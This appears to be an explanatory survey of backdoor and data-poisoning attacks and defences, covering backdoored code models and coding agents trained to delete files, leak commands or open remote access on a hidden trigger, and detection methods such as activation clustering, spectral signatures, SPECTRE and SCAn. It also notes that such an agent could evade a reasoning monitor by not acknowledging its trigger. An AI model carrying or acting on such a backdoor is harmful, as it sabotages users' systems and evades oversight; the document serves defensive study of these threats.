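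Of the defence's settings, the number of directions of variation used to score the examples mattered most. At the 1% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions, and 97.8% when it used three or fewer. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions looked slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Removing 15% of the training set instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78.4% to 67.3%. The model used to compute the features also mattered. CodeBERT's features were better for finding dead code and CodeT5's for finding renamed variables, though the margins of error were wide.

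Renamed variables were surprisingly the easiest trigger to defend against here, even though they evaded spectral signatures almost completely in 2023. The studies used different measures, but a filter that misses nearly all the poisoned examples should not stop the attack. Neither ranking of the triggers is reliable until somebody explains the discrepancy.

Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed, a common measure of a defence, is a poor predictor of whether the attack still works, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that is clean was a much better predictor, at 0.76. Calculating either measure requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so defenders could use them only in a test with examples they poisoned themselves.

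Tuning helped less on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 50% for grammatical dead code and from 25% to 12.5% for renamed variables, but fixed dead code still worked every time. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5, so they may come from as few as eight test functions.

Another weakness of the attacks was that every poisoned function had the same false summary. A defender could have found it by looking for repeated sentences, without using the features.

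### Coding agents

A coding agent can cause damage more directly than a false summary that misleads a programmer, because it edits files and runs commands. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which tested this kind of attack in the laboratory.

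The attacker in that study fine-tunes an openly available model on poisoned examples and publishes the result as an improved version. The trigger is in something the agent reads while working, such as a project file, so the user's request can be innocent. Syros and colleagues backdoored Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to delete the user's working files, leak the commands the user types, or give an outsider access to the computer.

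The models were tested on tasks similar to the training examples and on five public software projects unlike them. On the unfamiliar projects, the attacks succeeded 84% to 95% of the time when a quarter of the whole fine-tuning set was poisoned, and 33% to 63% of the time when a sixth was. In a test of one of the three harmful actions, poisoning about 8% or less of the set never worked on the unfamiliar projects, although some of these smaller shares worked on familiar tasks. The models almost never took the harmful action without the trigger.

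These shares are far higher than the 0.1% of pretraining text that Hu and colleagues poisoned to backdoor a command-line agent. Someone who publishes a whole dataset or model could realistically poison this much of the data, but someone who contributes a few examples to a large collection could not.

Poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary tasks, so the attacker then trained them on clean coding tasks using reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

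| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4 billion parameters | After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | After further clean training | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion parameters | After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
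| 9 billion parameters | After further clean training | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues conclude that the clean training recovers most or all of the lost performance. This holds for the smaller model, but for the larger one only if runs that hit the time limit are excluded. A customer comparing the larger model with the original would see a seven-point drop on SWE-bench Verified. The backdoor remained intact in both models, but the clean training lasted only 12 steps for one and 22 for the other, so longer training might still weaken it.

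The backdoor also worked, though less often, in software it had not been trained for. The poisoned examples came from Claude Code, a program that connects a model to a user's files and tools. The attack succeeded there 97% of the time with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one. In Codex CLI, which gives the model different tools, the rates were 37% and 63%.

The poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore catch this particular attack, although a larger model might learn to carry it out without acknowledging the trigger in writing.

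Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a malware scanner can look for malicious code packed into a model file, but a learned backdoor involves no such code. Limiting an agent's permissions is a useful precaution that doesn't depend on detection. Syros and colleagues point out that only these permissions limit the damage, so an agent without access to important files can't delete them.

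Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to backdoor an agent without poisoned data, and that advanced AI agents could identify the suspicious edits. Checking for tampered weights may not reveal a backdoor learned in training.

### Has anyone used such a backdoor?

All the attacks on malware detectors, code models and coding agents described above took place in laboratories, and none of these studies documents a deliberate hidden trigger in a product in use. The closest real case is the ransomware poisoning aimed at VirusTotal, which involved no known trigger. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen its neuron-editing technique in use either.

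Criminals have attacked people who build or use AI agents, but with ordinary malicious software. *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (Microsoft, 2026) analysed a fake code-editor add-on that gave attackers lasting remote access. A few weeks later, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained code that stole login credentials. In both cases the malicious behaviour was in the program code, not in anything a model had learned, although the headlines used the words "backdoor" and "poisoned". Attackers who can get a victim to install a tampered package have little need to poison a training set.

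## How does activation clustering find poisoned examples?

Developers who train on strangers' data can examine how the network processes each example. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this into a detection method. (They worked at IBM and are not the Chen and colleagues who ran the glasses attack.)

Activation clustering needs only the suspect training set and a network trained on it. Other backdoor defences at the time needed data that the defender already knew to be clean. One set of defences for handwritten digits needed 10,000 to 60,000 such images.

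### Same label, different reasons

A backdoored network gives the same label to poisoned examples and clean examples of the target class, but for different reasons. It labels a speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it detects that sign's features, while it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects both a stop sign and a sticker. Chen and colleagues reasoned that this difference should be visible in the network's activations.

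After the attack, the toy spam filter's score for an email is 4*c* + 8*b*, where *c* is the content and *b* the trigger. Suppose a network computes these two contributions in separate neurons of its last hidden layer. Each email is then a point with two coordinates.

| Email | Contribution of content, 4*c* | Contribution of trigger, 8*b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary spam | −4 | 0 | −4 |
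| Spam with the trigger, labelled legitimate | −4 | 8 | 4 |

Legitimate and poisoned emails both score 4, so the output cannot distinguish them. In feature space, however, the legitimate emails are at (4, 0) and the poisoned ones are at (−4, 8), a distance of √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3. The poisoned emails are closer to ordinary spam, at a distance of 8, than to the legitimate emails that share their label.

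### From activations to two groups

The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these activations by class.
4. Reduce each list of activations to about ten numbers.
5. Split each class into two groups.
6. Test whether either group is poisoned.

The first network is trained on the poisoned data, but nobody has to deploy it. It needs to have learned the backdoor, because otherwise it may not process the poisoned examples differently from clean ones. In their traffic-sign experiments, Chen and colleagues could not implant a backdoor when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class, so they had no backdoor to detect at those rates.

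Activation clustering uses only the last hidden layer's activations because including earlier layers made detection worse on MNIST. Early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, which reveal little about why an image received its label.

Sorting by class prevents ordinary differences between classes from determining the groups. If a defender split a whole set of traffic signs in two, one group might be stop signs and the other everything else. Within the speed-limit class, the stop signs with stickers stand out from the real speed-limit signs.

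The fourth step is necessary because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose each activation has a standard deviation of 1 within a group, and the centres of the honest and poisoned groups are 5 apart. With *d* dimensions, the squared distance between two examples averages 2*d* if they belong to the same group and 2*d* + 25 if they don't.

| Dimensions | Typical distance within a group | Typical distance between groups |
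|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

In 512 dimensions, examples from different groups are only about 1% farther apart than examples from the same group, but reducing the data to ten dimensions raises this to 50% if the reduction preserves the gap between the groups' centres.

Chen and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) describes each example as a mixture of components that are as statistically independent as possible. ICA worked better, and results were similar with 6, 10 or 14 components. Common ICA software also starts from the directions with the most variation, but then rescales them to vary equally. This rescaling may be why ICA worked better, since a direction with a lot of natural variation would otherwise dominate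 the distances between examples.

The fifth step uses 2-means, the two-group version of a standard algorithm called k-means. It places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This makes the following sum small, though not always as small as possible:

(sum of ‖*a* − *μ*₁‖² over group 1) + (sum of ‖*a* − *μ*₂‖² over group 2).

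Here *a* stands for an example's reduced activations, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two cluster centres. Chen and colleagues also tried three other clustering algorithms, but found that k-means performed best in speed and accuracy.

The clustering algorithm returns two groups even when the data have no natural groups. Given the evenly spaced numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, it can return {1, 2} and {3, 4}, because two centres fit the points more closely than one. It also splits a clean class in two, so a split alone is not evidence of poisoning.

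Very small groups are also a problem. The documentation of a widely used software library, scikit-learn's *Clustering*, recommends k-means for clusters of even size. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the honest and poisoned examples form two round, bell-shaped clouds of equal width, *D* standard deviations apart, and the poisoned examples make up a share *p* of the class. Separating the clouds gives a smaller sum than cutting across both of them only if

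*p*(1 − *p*)*D*² > 0.64.

The groups of clean and poisoned activations must be more than 2.2 standard deviations apart when 15% of the class is poisoned, and more than eight apart when 1% is.

### Three tests for a poisoned group

Suppose a class of 1,000 images labelled "5" contains 850 real fives and 150 fours with a trigger. Clustering with 2-means might split it into a group of 846 images, one of them poisoned, and a group of 154, of which 149 are poisoned. A clean class of 1,000 real fives might split into groups of 540 and 460.

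The most thorough test is *exclusionary reclassification*. The defender removes the suspicious group, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed images. Let *l* be the number of images that receive the label they had in the training set, and *p* the number that receive the most common other label. (This *p* is a count, not the share in the previous formula.) If *l*/*p* is below a threshold, normally 1, the defender treats the group as poisoned.

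Suppose the new network classifies the 154 removed images as 142 fours, six fives and six other digits. The ratio is 6/142, or about 0.04, so the group is poisoned. Most of the images are evidently fours, which also identifies the source class. In the clean class, the new network might classify 430 of the 460 removed images as fives and 20 as threes, a ratio of 21.5.

The defender should remove the smaller group first. If the defender removed the 846 clean images instead, the new network would have to learn what a five looks like from 154 images, almost all of them fours. It would probably misclassify the clean images, so that group would fail the test.

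Comparing the sizes of the groups takes much less computation. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 2-means almost always put poisoned and clean examples in different groups, so the smaller group's share of the class was close to the poisoning rate. Clean classes tended to split more evenly. The defender sets a limit at the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly poison, and flags any group below it. A limit of 35% flags the group of 154 images (15.4%) but not the group of 460 (46%).

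The third test uses the *silhouette score*, which GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, describes in terms of cohesion within a cluster and separation from the next one. For each example, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the other group. Its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the class's score is the average over all its examples. A score near 1 means two compact, distant groups, and a score near 0 means that the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If a class scores above it, the smaller group counts as poisoned, on the assumption that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

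The ten-dimensional distances in the earlier table give the poisoned class a score of (6.7 − 4.5)/6.7, or about 0.33. Cutting a single round cloud of points in half gives average distances of about 4.3 and 4.6, and a score of about 0.07.

| Test | Poisoned class | Clean class | Sign of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification ratio, *l*/*p* | 0.04 | 21.5 | Below 1 |
| Smaller group's share of the class | 15.4% | 46% | Below 35% |
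| Silhouette score | 0.33 | 0.07 | Above 0.10 to 0.15 |

### Results from 2018

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, using the all-to-all attack from BadNets, in which each digit with the trigger is labeled as the next digit. Poisoned images made up 10% of each class. The clustering correctly identified 99.97% of images as poisoned or clean, with an F1 score of 99.96 out of 100.

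They also applied the same reduction and 2-means to the raw pixels instead of the activations. This classified only 58.6% of images correctly, with an F1 score of 15.8, whereas labelling every image unpoisoned would have been about 90% accurate. The pixels contain the trigger, but they also contain all the variation in people's handwriting. With 33% of each class poisoned, clustering the pixels was 90.8% accurate, which fits the tendency of k-means to form groups of similar size.

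The traffic-sign experiment repeated the BadNets sticky-note attack on stop signs, using small pictures of signs in five classes. Activation clustering found every poisoned image with no false alarms, whether poisoned images made up 15% or 33% of the target class. It did equally well on film reviews with about 10% of the target class poisoned.

A class with several natural subgroups could be harder, because 2-means might separate the subgroups instead of the poison. Chen and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. They also combined poison from several source classes.

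| Source of the poison | Target class | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Merged 7, 8 and 9 | 99.93% | 99.78 |
| Merged 7, 8 and 9 | 0 | 99.98% | 99.95 |
| 7, 8 and 9 as separate classes | 0 | 99.97% | 99.9 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Merged 7, 8 and 9 | 99.9% | 99.68 |
| Stop and speed-limit signs | Warning signs | 100% | 100 |

Their explanation is that training forces the network to distinguish the source classes from the target class, but not to distinguish 7s from 8s once both have the same label. A plot of the activations supports this. The poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s lay close to the ordinary ones, as poisoned emails lie closer to spam in the toy model. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. The explanation is less reassuring for a pretrained network, which may have learned to distinguish the subgroups before the victim merged them.

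Every attack in these experiments used wrong labels and a fixed trigger, and poisoned at least 9% of the target class. Chen and colleagues argued that, to evade the method, a data contributor would need poisoned examples that produce activations similar to those of clean ones, whatever network design and settings the victim chooses. They called for more work on the question and saw no obvious way to do this, but attackers later found ways.

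### Weak spots in the tests

Finding two groups was easier than deciding whether one of them was poisoned. Chen and colleagues applied all three tests to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes, seven of which appear here.

| Class | Smaller group, poisoned | Smaller group, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Ratio *l*/*p*, poisoned | Ratio *l*/*p*, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
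| Digit 1 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Merged 7, 8 and 9 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Clustering split two clean classes, the digit 4 and the merged digits, 70/30. Flagging every class whose smaller group is under 35% of the class would wrongly flag both. Lowering the limit to just under 30% would avoid this, but it would only barely catch the poisoned warning signs, whose smaller group was 29% of the class.

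The silhouette score has the same problem. The warning signs scored 0.09 whether poisoned or clean, so no threshold could separate the two versions. The poisoned 2s scored 0.10, lower than some clean classes. Chen and colleagues suggest using trusted data, if available, to measure each class's normal score. That would give up the method's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need trusted data, and it would not have helped with the warning signs.

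Reclassification is clearly the best of the three tests, though it requires at least one more training run. In all ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned version and at least 3.54 for the clean one. Some of these ratios don't match the percentages printed with them. For the poisoned reviews, 5% kept their label and 95% went to the source class, which gives a ratio of about 0.05, not the printed 0.01. These errors don't affect the conclusion, because none of the ratios is near 1.

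### What the groups contain

A person can also inspect the groups before deleting anything. For images, Chen and colleagues shrink all the pictures in a group and arrange them in a mosaic, or average them into a single picture. The average of the suspicious group in the speed-limit class was recognisably a stop sign with a sticky note. In the class for the digit 0, the suspicious group's average looked like a 9, the digit the poisoned images came from.

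In a test on film reviews, the attacker had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. Activation clustering divided the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews. To summarise each group, Chen and colleagues listed its main topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. They ignored words common throughout the dataset and reduced the rest to their stems.

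The larger group's topics included "bad", "dull" and "never", as expected for negative reviews. In the smaller group, the signature came first in both topics, followed by words such as "good", "fun" and "funni". One of its reviews read "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse". The summary therefore showed both the trigger and the wrong labels.

These summaries would be less informative for other attacks. A list of common words would not reveal a trigger based on sentence structure, although praise among reviews labeled negative would still look wrong. If a clean-label attack used a faint trigger, a person might notice nothing unusual in either group.

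### Repairing the model

A defender who has found the poisoned examples can delete them and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster repair, which is to give the examples their correct labels and continue training the existing network on them.

In the toy filter, if the defender only deletes the poisoned emails and continues training, the trigger's weight, *v*, stays at 8 because clean emails don't affect it. If the defender instead relabels the poisoned emails as spam, each one pushes *v* down with a force of 0.982, as strongly as it pushed *v* up at the start of the attack.

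Chen and colleagues tested this repair on an MNIST network trained on a dataset that was 33% poisoned. On a mixture of clean and trigger-carrying test images, the network misclassified between 31% and 35% of each class before the repair and at most 1.6% afterwards. The repair took 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 for training from scratch. Each of the 14 epochs covered only the relabelled images, so if those were a third of the dataset, the repair processed about one-seventeenth as many images as training from scratch.

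Relabelling requires knowing the correct labels, which reclassification can often supply. Reclassification gave a less clear result for the speed-limit signs, where the new network classified only 45% of the removed images as stop signs, although it classified none as speed limits. Relabelling does not help against a clean-label attack, because the labels are already correct.

### Software

IBM included activation clustering in its free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced a version with this method at the Black Hat security conference. The toolbox's white paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), demonstrates the image mosaics on the digit 5.

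The toolbox is still in use. In 2026, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, listed 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest version and showed about 27,700 downloads in 30 days. This figure does not show how many people use activation clustering, because it includes automated downloads and the toolbox contains many other tools.

According to its current documentation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* module can reduce the dimensions with PCA, ICA or t-SNE, which was designed mainly for plotting. It supports only k-means for clustering. Users can identify suspicious groups by size or by distance, then recheck them with exclusionary reclassification. The toolbox also includes the relabelling repair. The documentation includes a warning about the method's limitations and a link to a paper on them.

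The size option marks the smaller group as poisoned, however large it is. In the ten clean classes that Chen and colleagues tested, the smaller group averaged 40% of the class. A user who deleted these groups without a second test would lose a large part of a clean dataset.

Another package, described in TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, has a safer default. It flags a group only if the class has a high silhouette score (threshold 0.1) and the group makes up less than 35% of the class. On the 2018 results, these settings would still miss the poisoned warning signs (score 0.09) and flag the clean merged digits (score 0.11, smaller group 30%). The poisoned 2s, at 0.10, would be borderline.

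### How researchers use it in 2026

Researchers now use activation clustering mostly as a standard for comparison, or as one part of a larger defence. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) calls it a routine baseline and tests it on a small-square trigger with wrong labels, using PCA and a size limit of 35%.

On chest X-rays, activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average, whether they made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, it found 91.6% at the 1% rate and 96.0% at the 5% rate, but none at the 10% rate, even though the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

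The 35% size limit probably explains this failure. Relabelling 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set as one class doubles the size of that class, so half of it is poisoned. A correct split would produce two equal groups, both above the limit. At the 5% rate, a third of the class is poisoned, which is just below the limit. Tamang did not inspect the groups, so 2-means may also have failed to separate the poison.

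The method also raised false alarms in two of five training runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, flagging 1,731 of the 50,000 images in one run and 1,499 in the other. Tamang does not explain this, but the counts would be consistent with a single class of 5,000 images splitting about 65/35 in one run and 70/30 in the other. Chen and colleagues had seen 70/30 splits in clean classes in 2018.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested activation clustering as a baseline against four newer clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. It stopped one, while lowering clean accuracy by five percentage points, and barely affected the other three.

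*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies activation clustering to models that write code. It also tries agglomerative clustering, which starts with single examples and repeatedly merges them into larger groups. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses activation clustering in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It also runs spectral signatures, and treats an example as suspicious if either method flags it.

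In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025) classifies activation clustering as training-data sanitisation and notes that such methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data. An attacker who poisons less may escape detection but risks a weaker backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues recommend inspecting activations as one layer of a defence, to decide which models need closer examination and to guide their repair.

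## How else can poisoned examples be found in feature space?

Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and works poorly when one group is very small. A defender can instead score every example by how unusual its features are and remove only those with the highest scores. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a score based on the direction in which a class's features vary most.

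### Spectral signatures

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and then works through the classes one at a time:

1. Average the features of all examples in the class, and subtract this average, *h̄*, from each example's features, *h*.
2. Find the direction *v* along which the centred features vary most.
3. Give each example the score ((*h* − *h̄*)·*v*)², its squared distance from the average, measured along *v* only.
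4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.
5. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and removes one and a half times that number because the ranking is imperfect. The defender doesn't know the target class in advance, so removes this many examples from every class. With ten classes and a limit of 250, the defender discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

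Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The trigger was a single pixel or a small X or L. These are five of their eight main tests with 250 poisoned images, or about 5% of the target class:

| Target class | Attack success before | Poisoned images left after removal | Attack success after | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
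| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cat (another trigger) | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In all eight tests, attack success fell to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Tran and colleagues write that 250 images can produce a success rate above 90%, and four of the eight attacks reached that level. The method missed the most poisoned examples where the backdoor was weakest, presumably because a network that relies less on the trigger also represents it less strongly in its features.

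When Tran and colleagues created a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into "pets", the method still removed every poisoned car from that class. It could not detect the poison when applied to raw pixels instead of features.

### When it succeeds

The method depends on the poison causing more variation than anything else in the class. Suppose 5% of a class is poisoned, the centres of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance *d* apart, and each group has a variance of 1 along the line between them. The variance of the whole class along that line is then

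1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × *d*² = 1 + 0.0475*d*².

Suppose also that the clean images have a variance of 3 in some other direction, perhaps because some have light backgrounds and others dark ones. The method finds the poison only if the poison causes a variance greater than 3.

| Distance *d* | Variance with 5% poisoned | Variance with 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.76 (missed) | 1.16 (missed) |
| 7 | 3.33 (found) | 1.49 (missed) |
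| 15 | 11.69 (found) | 3.23 (found) |

At a distance of *d* = 4, the defender ranks the images by background and throws away clean ones. The defender avoids this only if *d* exceeds about 6.5 when 5% of the class is poisoned, or about 14 when 1% is.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the groups almost completely if *d*² is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is the largest variance within either group in any direction and *ε* is the poisoned share. In the example, the distance *d* must be at least 19 to meet this condition, which is much more than the method needs to find the right direction.

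### SPECTRE: rescaling the features first

At *d* = 4, the poison is four standard deviations away from the clean images, but the background direction varies more and hides it. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by rescaling the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, it would divide the background direction by √3, which reduces its variance from 3 to 1. The trigger direction would then have the largest variance, which stays at 1.76.

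But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Rescaling by the poisoned class's ordinary variances, 3 and 1.76, turns both into 1 and erases the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same point: after ordinary rescaling, a search for the most variable direction returns a random one. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimate, which a small share of extreme examples can't distort much. It needs many examples per dimension, so they first reduce the 4,096 features to at most about 100, choosing the number automatically.

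They also changed the score, because poison can be spread over several directions. Their score, taken from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), counts every direction but gives much more weight to those along which the data still vary a lot after rescaling. In one test with 500 poisoned images, a score based only on the most variable direction left 118 of them in the data, while their score left none.

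The table gives the number of poisoned images that SPECTRE removed with different kinds of rescaling.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No rescaling | Ordinary estimate | Robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel, 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Faint stripes, 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |

Ordinary rescaling helped more than the example suggests, but only the robust version was reliable.

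Hayase and colleagues built SPECTRE for attacks that leave a weak spectral signature, either because they use few poisoned images or because they vary the trigger. In one such attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three pixels, and the attacker later uses all three together. These are the attack success rates after each defence:

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
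|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the attack more successful, because removing clean images raised the poisoned share of the class. The method's failure with 250 poisoned images is surprising, since Tran and colleagues removed almost all the poison in most of their tests with that number. The networks were similar, so the classes and the chosen pixel may explain the difference. The comparison is also unfair to activation clustering, because Hayase and colleagues specified which group to remove images from but removed a fixed number of them at random.

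SPECTRE needs no clean data, but the defender must make an assumption about how many examples are poisoned. In all nine tests on the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, it also removed every poisoned image, even when there were only 62.

### SCAn: one group or two?

In a source-specific attack, some training images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to use the trigger and the content together, and the trigger no longer dominates the features. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that the poisoned images then overlap with the clean ones when plotted along the two directions in which a class's features vary most.

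Their detector, SCAn, uses information from all the classes at once. It treats an example's features as the sum of two parts:

*h* = (centre of its group) + (variation).

For faces, the variation would include pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that it follows the same distribution in every class, and uses clean images to estimate its size in each direction. A clean class should have one centre and a poisoned class two. For each class, SCAn therefore computes

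*J* = (sum of squared distances to one centre) − (sum of squared distances to the nearer of two centres),

measuring distance in units of the normal variation, much as SPECTRE does after rescaling.

As with 2-means, a second centre improves the fit even for a clean class. In a round cloud of 1,000 clean examples, *J* is about 640. If 5% are poisoned and lie at a distance of 4 from the rest, *J* is about 1,000 × 0.0475 × 16 = 760. The difference is modest, so SCAn compares the classes with one another and flags any whose *J* is far above the median.

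Tang and colleagues backdoored 1,376 road-sign models with each kind of attack. They set each detector to catch 95% of the poisoned classes and measured how many clean classes it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Trigger works on every class | Trigger works on one source class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% |

SCAn had 1,000 clean images for this test. In other experiments, clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. An attacker can make detection harder by planting several backdoors with different target labels, because more classes then look unusual. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss some poisoned classes at eight or more triggers.

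### Beatrix: correlations between features

Dynamic triggers also make detection harder because they can give each poisoned image a different pattern. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduced a detector for such attacks that checks which features are active together, using a Gram matrix, a table of the products of every pair of features.

Suppose the clean images of a class have two features with values either (1, 3) or (3, 1), so their product is always 3. In a poisoned image with the values (3, 3), each feature would look normal on its own, but the product is 9. Beatrix learns the normal range of such products, including products of higher powers, from clean images of each class, and flags examples that fall too far outside it.

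### Combining two detectors on chest X-rays

Researchers were still testing these ideas in 2026. Tamang combined spectral signatures with activation clustering to see whether two imperfect detectors would do better together. The combined score of an example is

½ × (its spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1) + ½ × (1 if clustering flags it, otherwise 0).

The medical data were 4,708 small chest X-rays. The attacker added a white square to images showing pneumonia and relabelled them as normal. In the table, detection is the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one. The fifth column gives the highest figure a spectral rank could reach, given the class sizes.

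| Data | Poisoned share of the whole set | Poisoned share of the target class | Detection, spectral alone | Highest possible, spectral alone | Detection, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.963 |
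| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.545 |

Combining the methods improves on spectral signatures for X-rays, as Tamang concludes, mainly because clustering identifies the target class. Within that class, the spectral ranking was already nearly perfect. Its overall figure was lower because ranking each class's images from 0 to 1 gives even classes without poison some top-ranked images. Clustering by itself had found nearly all the poisoned X-rays.

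Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate. Tamang does not explain why the spectral score failed, but a likely reason is the poisoned share of the class. When half of a class is poisoned, its average lies midway between the clean and poisoned examples. The two groups are then equally far from the average but on opposite sides, and squaring the distance removes that difference.

Tamang also tried flagging only the images that both methods flagged. In one run on X-rays, this caught 145 of 235 poisoned images, while clustering alone caught all 235, and neither produced false alarms. The combined rule could not have caught more, because the spectral method flagged only the top tenth of each class, which was 145 images in the target class.

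### SCR: subtracting what clean images can explain

*SCR* (the name stands for "semantic counterfactual residualization") tries to remove natural variation from each image individually. The defender supplies 30 clean reference images per class. For each suspect image, the method looks for the mixture of references from the same class that best reproduces its features, by minimising

‖*h* − Σ *α*ⱼ*h*ⱼ‖² + *λ*‖*α*‖².

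Here *h*ⱼ are the features of the references, and the weights *α*ⱼ must be non-negative and add up to one. The last term penalizes mixtures that rely on very few references. The residual is the difference between the image's features and this mixture.

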